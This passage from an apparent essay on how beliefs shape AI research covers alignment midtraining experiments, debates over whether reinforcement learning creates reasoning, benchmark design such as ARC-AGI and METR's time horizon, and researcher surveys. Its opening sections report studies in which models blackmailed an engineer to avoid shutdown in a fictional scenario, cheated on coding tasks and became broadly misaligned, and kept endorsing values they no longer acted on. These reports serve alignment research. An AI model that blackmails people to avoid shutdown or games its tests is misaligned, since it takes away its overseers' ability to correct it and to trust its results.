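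This reversal is a small case of counterperformativity, because describing AI as misaligned led to a model that fitted the description less well. The researchers suggest that post-training has a clearer target when the model already has a clear representation of bad behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, because adding misaligned text only in mid-training left the model worse than the baseline after the same post-training, at 45 percent. Warnings about AI could make models worse, better or neither, depending on when they enter the training data and what training follows.

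OpenAI tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described three training runs: one with 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, one with the same amount of misaligned documents, and one with neither. All three models then learned to reason through examples and RL on mathematics, code and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

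On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On tests of ordinary conversation, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents had similar results on most measures, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as a coding problem it could pass only by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly.

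The misaligned documents did not make the model behave worse in conversation, as they should have if models simply became what they read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, so it picked up good behaviour more readily in later training. Alternatively, the documents may have made the model better at noticing when it was being tested. The experiment is a serious problem for the strong version of Turner's hypothesis, although it covers only one dataset, added at one stage of training.

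Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little later training it takes to override such text. They invented a world in which an AI chooses ships for trading voyages, and mid-trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about it. Some models got documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of rules, and others got documents in which dispatchers maximise profit. The researchers then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the motives were later made to conflict, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

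They repeated this after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a test made up only of questions about its values would have missed the change.

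*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes another experiment in which a model's stated beliefs were misleading. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned in unrelated ways. The researchers tried to prevent this in a model by training it on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable and useful to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat through RL, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. In a separate test, documents did steer later learning when they linked cheating to ethical views the model had no reason to connect with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more reliably than they can break an old one.

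Together, these experiments suggest that the text about AI in a model's training data affects its behaviour most where later training does not settle that behaviour. Even a few clear examples can outweigh a very large amount of description.

### A lab that writes its own stories

Anthropic acted on the hypothesis after reporting in 2025 that Claude and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations. The scenario required the model to act on its own using software tools. They argue that, without training for that situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

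*Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Anthropic then trained models on documents about its constitution, the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to those principles. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

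This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction. Another remedy in the same work, which didn't use stories about AI, also suggests caution. The team trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour across three scenarios from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

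Anthropic's results look better than OpenAI's partly because the two labs asked different questions. OpenAI followed the documents with RL for reasoning and no safety training. Anthropic followed them with RL that targeted harmful behaviour, so later training pushed in the same direction as the documents. Its documents also described one particular character in detail instead of AIs in general. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of what they should value. This agrees with the 90 percent result in the shipping experiment, where later examples also left the choice of motive open.

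Both routes operate at Anthropic. Its researchers believed that text about AI shapes models, so they wrote some, and it changed the models trained on it. This evidence isn't circular, because they compared those models with others not trained on the text, and the comparison could have shown no difference, as OpenAI's mostly did.

### What DeepSeek-R1 seemed to show

The dispute over reasoning is about researchers' choices, not what models read about AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described an experimental version called R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model examples of good reasoning before starting reinforcement learning (RL). For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that step and applied RL directly to its base model, which had no post-training. The reward followed simple rules, based mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

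R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers became much longer, and it began to stop, recheck a step and try again. DeepSeek's researchers called one such passage an "aha moment". Many readers concluded that reasoning emerges from RL without anyone teaching it. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described these behaviours as arising "spontaneously" from the model's interaction with its RL environment.

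That interpretation depends on what the model could do before RL, which other researchers could check. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined base models and found that DeepSeek's already produced "aha" self-corrections before RL, though RL may have made them more common or more useful.

They also found that the growing length of the answers was partly an artefact of the training method, which divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000 tokens receive the same total penalty, each token in the longer one gets a tenth as much. Training therefore discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones. Observers had taken the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer.

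### Habits that must come first

Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why RL works much better on some models than on others. They gave the same RL training to two small models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30.

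Before RL began, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack from dead ends, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers therefore gave Llama a few examples of these habits and two others: setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. After that, RL improved Llama about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples had wrong answers, as long as they showed the habits. The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text they had selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits, and Llama again improved about as much as Qwen.

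This is the clearest evidence that choices about earlier data affect what RL seems to achieve. The same RL procedure produced a different outcome when only what Llama had learned beforehand was changed. A researcher might have decided that RL does little for reasoning after trying it only on the original Llama, or that it does a great deal after trying it only on Qwen.

### Gains from random rewards

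Model families can also respond differently to the same rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematical version of Qwen with rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a common set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and rewards for giving a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed with Llama and with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

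A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, but it can strengthen what the model already does. The training method limits how much each update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Over many random updates, this favours tokens that were already likely. Qwen often worked through problems by writing computer code, without running it, and did better when it did so. Training increased the share of answers that used this method from 65 percent to over 90, even with meaningless rewards. Llama and OLMo had no equally useful habit for a random reward to strengthen.

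Wu and colleagues (2025) suggested a less flattering explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that some of Qwen's gains from RL may have come from recalling answers. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked to continue, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a test published after Qwen's release, it completed none. Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have appeared in any training data. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random or wrong rewards did not.

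The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the surprising gains come from Qwen's earlier training. But the results on clean problems also support RL, since a correct reward taught the model something that a random one couldn't. The results undermine evidence that consists only of a higher score on a well-known test, from a single family of models, with no comparison against a useless reward.

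### New abilities or better use of old ones

A base model might be able to solve a problem but do so only rarely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested for this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts, often in the hundreds.

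For example, suppose the base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 80 percent on one and lowers it to zero on the other.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99% |
| After RL | 40% | 50% |

The RL model is eight times better at solving the problems on the first try, but it can no longer solve one of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they already had, and narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

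A model given many attempts can pass this test by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23 percent chance of finding the right one at least once in 256 attempts. A base model guesses much better than that, and it may reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. The result also depends on how long the RL lasts and which tasks it includes, and the academic experiments of 2025 used far less RL than leading labs do.

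*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the distinction between new and old abilities is partly false, because improving old abilities can let a model solve problems it couldn't before. RL can't reward a correct solution that a model never produces, but it can reward success on smaller tasks, and these improvements multiply over the steps of a longer problem. If a base model gets each step right half the time, its chance of solving a 20-step problem is about one in a million, so it would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. It would still solve two-step problems a quarter of the time, which is often enough for RL to improve it. If training on short problems raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12 percent of the time.

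Someone would say that RL improved a skill the model already had if they looked at the individual steps, or that it created a new ability if they looked at the whole problem. The disagreement resembles the one over emergent abilities, where gradual gains on each token produced a sudden jump in the score for complete answers.

By late 2026 the dispute had become more specific. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes it as established that base models can already backtrack and check their work, but says that researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities. It cites one study in which reasoning models mainly learned when to use these habits, and another in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for one of the Qwen models, recovered much of the gain from RL. Based on its own experiments on hard competition problems, it attributes RL's contribution to a few decisions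 that the base model wouldn't make. These can matter a great deal, since one early mistake can ruin the rest of a long proof.

RL is still important. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and a skill that a model uses once in a thousand attempts has little practical value until it becomes reliable. But the experiments refute the simplest interpretation of R1-Zero, that the base model contributed general knowledge and RL supplied the reasoning.

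### How a data choice can confirm a belief about RL

Suppose a team believes that RL creates reasoning. It picks a base model on which RL is known to work well, which in 2025 often meant Qwen, and measures progress on a popular mathematics test. The score rises sharply, and the team reports another success for RL. Every number in the report may be accurate, but the team chose a model that already had the right reasoning habits and a test that the model may have seen in earlier training. If the team had believed that reasoning comes mainly from the data used before RL, it would have compared several base models and found that the same RL gave very different results.

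This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model on which RL works is more convenient to study, and results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same model.

The same thing could happen inside a lab on a larger scale. A lab that expects RL to work well has good reason to add worked solutions that include checking and backtracking to its mid-training data, which then makes RL work better. If the lab compares scores only before and after the RL stage, it will credit the whole gain to RL and invest more in it, including more data of that kind. This would be effective performativity, since the belief changed the data and the data changed the result. It would also be Barnesian in a limited sense, because RL would produce more reasoning in that lab's models than it would have without the belief.

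But outside researchers tested the belief within about six months of R1's release by checking the base models, switching model families, randomising the rewards and writing new problems. They could do this because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had published their models' parameters, and because small RL experiments are cheap. Lock-in was weak for much the same reason as with the 2020 scaling rule. For the largest closed models, the equivalent experiment would repeat the RL on a base model whose mid-training left out the worked solutions, and only the labs that own those models can run it.

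## How believers and sceptics design different tests

In the dispute over reasoning, reinforcement learning (RL) looked much better when each model had one attempt per problem than when it had hundreds. Anyone who writes a test makes choices such as how many attempts to allow, and people with different theories of ability choose differently.

A teacher who thinks being good at arithmetic means fluency might set a hundred easy sums with a five-minute limit, while one who thinks it means understanding might set three unfamiliar problems, allow an hour and give marks for method. They would probably rank the same class differently. They could also disagree about whether a good score means beating the other pupils or matching an accountant.

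The theory still matters once the answers are in. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven open models on eight language tasks and analysed the results under four theories of ability, mostly borrowed from educational testing. The simplest takes the average mark, as nearly all AI benchmarks do. Another, item response theory, allows for the difficulty of each question. In its basic form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

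P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model that gets 70 percent of the questions right has an ability about 0.85 above their difficulty. The same score therefore corresponds to an ability of −0.15 on easy questions (b = −1) and 1.85 on hard ones (b = 1).

The other two theories divide ability into skills. Under one, poor results on a film recommendation task counted as weak social reasoning. The other included a separate skill for knowledge of the world, which accounted for much of the poor performance, so the same models scored markedly higher on social reasoning. The first two theories mostly agreed on which models were best, so the choice of theory affected the ranking less than the diagnosis, which a lab needs to fix a weakness.

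Jo and Wilson also point out that these theories treat a person's mistakes as random. But a model's score can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings or the surrounding text, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove this error.

### The evaluation trap

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks can change what researchers mean by an ability. Researchers first assume that a good score on a test is evidence of the broader ability the test is named after, an assumption he calls transferability. Developers then build systems to score well, and the field gradually redefines the ability as whatever those systems do. Kalaitzidis calls this circularity. It produces "behaviourally approximate" systems, which act like a capable system under test conditions but lack the mechanism the ability requires.

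Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Circularity also changes people's idea of what they are measuring. If a hospital shortens its recorded waiting times by registering patients late, the record is wrong, but everyone still knows what a short wait is. If researchers measured reasoning only with mathematics problems that have checkable answers, they might eventually use "reasoning" to mean skill at such problems, and then no one would notice what the problems failed to test.

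Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, who complain that current AI systems learn almost nothing once developers release them. Their design would keep learning from observation and action. To test it, they would count how many trials it needs to learn a new task and how many hours of language it needs to reach a child's level, and compare both numbers with those for humans. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human numbers without learning in the way they describe.

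If a system could learn any new task in as few trials as a person, most people would say that it learns well, whatever its mechanism. Kalaitzidis argues that the mechanism still matters because a system that only approximates a capability would behave differently from one that has it in conditions outside the test. He says his approach should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions just as well as tests designed around mechanisms, but he leaves that comparison to later work.

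His boldest claim, that the limits this process creates are "not visible from within the paradigm", is wrong as a general claim about AI research. François Chollet was working at Google when he published the first ARC test in 2019 as a criticism of how the field measured intelligence. Machine-learning researchers also found the scoring effect behind many emergent abilities and the memorised problems behind some of Qwen's gains from RL.

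In each of those cases, though, researchers could compare the suspicious score with something else, such as another metric or a fresh set of problems. They would have no such warning about an ability that nobody had thought to test. This weaker version of the claim is plausible but hard to check, because any hidden limit that researchers could cite as an example would be one they had already found.

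### Opposite readings of the same results

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes to two views of intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many kinds, each suited to a particular environment, and that ranking them on one scale makes little sense.

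When a larger model improves on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see a system optimised for human benchmarks. When a model fails at planning, realists expect more training or an added component to fix it, while pluralists take the failure as a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way. Some of these disagreements are testable. If pluralists say there is a limit to language models' physical common sense, a model that passes new tests of it is evidence against that claim.

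Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' views from their methods, including the benchmarks they build, so it is hard to use their examples as evidence that the views caused the methods. They also class ARC as a realist test because it measures intelligence with a single score. Chollet doubted that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence, but like many believers in scaling, he thought there was one thing to measure, so a thorough pluralist would reject both his test and the tests those believers use.

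### ARC-AGI

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On this view, a system that plays chess very well after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new game in ten minutes. In the first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so broader knowledge should not help.

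OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached 95.8 percent in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the scoring follows from Chollet's definition. If people need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

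(h/a)²,

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. In practice, the foundation stops a model at five times the human number, partly to save money. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing the first three as efficiently as a person earns at most 40 percent.

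Measuring efficiency by the number of actions leaves out the cost of choosing them. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September 2026 cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. People would still be well ahead if the test measured efficiency by cost.

The human comparison also depends on who is counted. The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The target for each level comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. The original ARC had a similar problem. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people scored 97 and 98 percent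 on the original ARC's private tasks, while crowd-workers averaged 64 percent on a public set.

The ARC Prize Foundation designs every version of ARC-AGI to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The best models scored 0.5 percent or less when ARC-AGI-3 came out, but a low score at launch mostly confirms that the designers succeeded. How quickly scores rise afterwards is more informative.

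| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model's private reasoning disappears after every action, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI found that these two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. The company argued that both features match how its models are trained and sold. The foundation wanted the same minimal setup for every company and believed that a truly general system should cope with it. In September it began publishing both scores.

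Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to tests that measure different things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level in the adapted setup, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard setup. It could work out nearly all the games when it remembered its own reasoning, so for this model the standard setup mainly measured how well it managed its notes. Not all other companies' models need this help to score well. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the standard setup.

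### Whether labs built towards ARC

The foundation thinks that labs' training data came to cover the first two versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The private test's tasks are new, but they may closely resemble ones the model has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not that Google trained it for the test, since such material is all over the internet.

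Small specialised systems also do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar score a year earlier, on a different set of tasks. Nobody would call the small model generally intelligent, so a score in that range is not, by itself, good evidence of general intelligence.

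The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for by publishing only 25 games and keeping 110 private ones that differ from them. Its early trials suggested this worked. With software researchers had tailored to a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

OpenAI paid attention to the test. It published its analysis of the setup in July 2026 and featured Astra's score of 99.9 percent in its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. But the memory features can't account for most of the gain, since GPT-5.6 Sol had them too and reached only 38.3 percent on the easier public games. OpenAI was also already using these features in its products, so it didn't invent them for ARC. Astra also improved at many other things, including research mathematics, and practice on small games would hardly explain those gains.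 The most likely explanation is a broad improvement, perhaps with some practice on similar games, though only OpenAI knows what was in the training data.

Before the launch, the test's designers expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more actions than a person. ARC Prize reported that Astra instead used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

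Not all sceptics outside the foundation saw a defeat. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, noticed that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He may be right that such models are useful, but Astra is a general-purpose language model and built them without anyone designing a separate symbolic system, which believers in scaling would also have hoped for.

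### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Puzzles let the researchers raise the difficulty step by step and check every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had room to continue. The Apple team saw this as evidence of a basic limit.

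The researcher Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with help from Claude and later said had started as a joke. One of his objections showed that part of the test was invalid. The larger versions of a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river had no solution, so the models scored zero for failing to solve them.

Lawsen also objected that the tallest towers required more moves than the models could write out. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write one. The output limit explains failures on the tallest towers, but models were already failing at around ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves and fits within the limit.

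All-or-nothing scoring could explain much of the rest, as it did for many emergent abilities. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve puzzles with eight discs 77 percent of the time, ten discs 36 percent of the time and twelve discs under 2 percent of the time. The study also had no human comparison group, and few people could list a thousand moves in their heads without a mistake.

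Whether the result shows a failure of reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. Someone who thinks it means carrying out a long procedure exactly, without tools, will say these models couldn't do it, but someone who thinks it includes finding an easier way will accept the program as a better answer than the list.

### Meta's tests of physical reasoning

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for years that language models can't understand the physical world by learning from text. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a scene, along with three tests of physical reasoning. IntPhys 2 uses pairs of clips that are the same until something impossible happens in one of them, such as an object vanishing. MVPBench uses pairs of nearly identical videos, with one question that has a different answer for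 each video. CausalVQA contains questions about what would have happened if something had been different, or what will happen next.

The tasks reflect LeCun's theory, since they measure what a model like V-JEPA 2 is meant to learn. The scoring can reflect it too. On IntPhys 2, a video predictor can pass by making a larger prediction error on the impossible clip, while a language model has to give its answer in words. But Meta did not choose tests that its own model would win. It reported that V-JEPA 2 and the other leading models scored well below people, who scored 85 to 95 percent.

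MVPBench also deals well with one of Kalaitzidis's worries. A model that ignores the video and guesses from the question will give the same answer for both clips, so it will get one wrong. The test gives credit only if both answers are right, so this shortcut earns none. The test doesn't need a theory of what mechanism a model should use instead.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from a few seconds to many hours of skilled work. They timed people on them, had AI models try the same tasks and fitted a curve of roughly this form:

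P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β = 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

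In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do most of its test tasks. To measure longer horizons, METR needs harder tasks, and timing people on those means paying experts for days or weeks of work.

Unlike ARC, the time horizon gives a model full credit for using what it already knows. A programmer may need an hour to learn an unfamiliar library that the model encountered many times in training. This suits METR because it wants to know what work AI could do, whether by learning or by remembering.

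Critics object that the tasks are too tidy. Most have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas real work often involves vague instructions and colleagues who disagree. METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks. The results also depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so a "five-hour task" could take someone who knows the code less than an hour. Horizons also vary by subject, as a pluralist would expect. METR later found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks. Forecasters rely mostly on the growth rate, which is more reliable than any single horizon because using slower people as the baseline raises every model's horizon by about the same factor.

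### When a sceptic's test corrects a belief

A sceptic's test is most useful when it could also prove the sceptic wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation predicted that AI would need more actions than people to complete ARC-AGI-3, then counted the actions each took, so the results could have contradicted its prediction. No model could have passed the unsolvable river puzzles, so they could not have proved the sceptics wrong. Hidden tasks also make a test more informative, because a high score on tasks a model may have seen before proves little to either side.

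ARC-AGI-1 probably corrected the view among believers that more pretraining alone would soon yield every ability. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, models with only pretraining still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of scaling, while reasoning models did well. This is good evidence against that view. It is much less clear that the test persuaded labs to develop reasoning models, since these also brought gains in mathematics and programming.

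A test redirects effort when developers can raise the score in ways that don't help elsewhere. The ARC competitions of 2026 attracted 8,466 teams. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It combined an open model with many adjustments to fit the contest's rules, time limits and hardware. Some of that work, such as running a large model on modest chips, is useful elsewhere. Testing the same system on problems its makers had never considered would show how much of the rest is useful too. High scores on ARC also don't guarantee a reliable product. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says users were complaining of faults in the model that had just scored 100 percent.

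The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. It said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system had general intelligence, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its mind after AI scored well. But a sceptic who keeps designing tests around what AI still does badly will always have a low score to cite. How long AI takes to beat each test is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about twenty months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months on the adapted setup.

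## What surveys and publication records show about the field's beliefs

The people who design famous benchmarks or run large labs are a tiny fraction of AI researchers. Surveys can show whether other researchers share their beliefs, and publication records can show what those researchers work on.

### The 2022 metasurvey

The most useful survey on scaling comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They called it a metasurvey because they asked people for their own opinions and then for a guess at how many of their colleagues agreed.

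Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, but had no neutral option. They made their guesses in bands of 20 percentage points. In total, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5 percent of everyone who qualified.

The statement about scaling was a strong claim that larger versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could exist this century.

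| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling known methods will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey, but uncertainty about colleagues' views may explain part of it. Respondents who had no idea what their colleagues thought and picked a band at random would guess 50 percent on average, so uncertainty pulls guesses towards the middle. The average guess on scaling was 47 percent, close to what random picking would produce.

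Two other questions give better evidence that respondents misjudged the field. Half of them thought that explicit representations of language structure, such as grammar, would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51 percent said the same about strong assumptions that experts build into a system. The average guesses were between 31 and 39 percent, which was 12 to 19 points too low. A drift towards 50 percent can't explain these errors, because it would have made the guesses more accurate. Respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues still saw a need for something besides scale.

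The sample was far from random. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, while the Asia-Pacific region had 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members. More than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter. About 73 percent worked in academia and 22 percent in industry, and this mix affected some results. For example, 82 percent of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. But even an equal mix of the two groups would have produced 70 percent, close to the reported 74.

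Michael and colleagues also warn that some respondents may have used their answers to signal a position. A researcher who thinks scale already gets plenty of attention might agree that there is "too much focus" on it to push back against that attention, regardless of what they expect larger models to achieve.

### When researchers misjudge their colleagues

Researchers who misjudge what their colleagues believe could steer their work by a view that few people hold. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they expect reviewers not to value it. Others may waste pages defending a position that most readers already accept.

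Suppose that three reviewers read each paper, and that an author wants to avoid anyone who thinks scaling will solve everything. An author who believes that 47 percent of colleagues think so would put the chance of getting at least one such reviewer at 85 percent, but if the true figure is 17 percent, the chance is 43 percent. If the higher number leads the author to drop a project on grammar, other researchers see one fewer paper on grammar. If many authors do this, conference programmes fill up with work on large models, and everyone has more reason to think that their colleagues believe in scale. This would be Barnesian performativity, in which a belief helps confirm itself, though here the belief is about what other researchers think.

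The survey had no question about whether respondents had changed topics or rejected a paper because of what they thought others believed. Researchers also do little of the interdisciplinary work that 82 percent of them want, and Michael and colleagues suggest this may simply be because few know how to get useful results from it. If so, correcting researchers' views of their colleagues would change little.

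### Later surveys, and the gap between universities and labs

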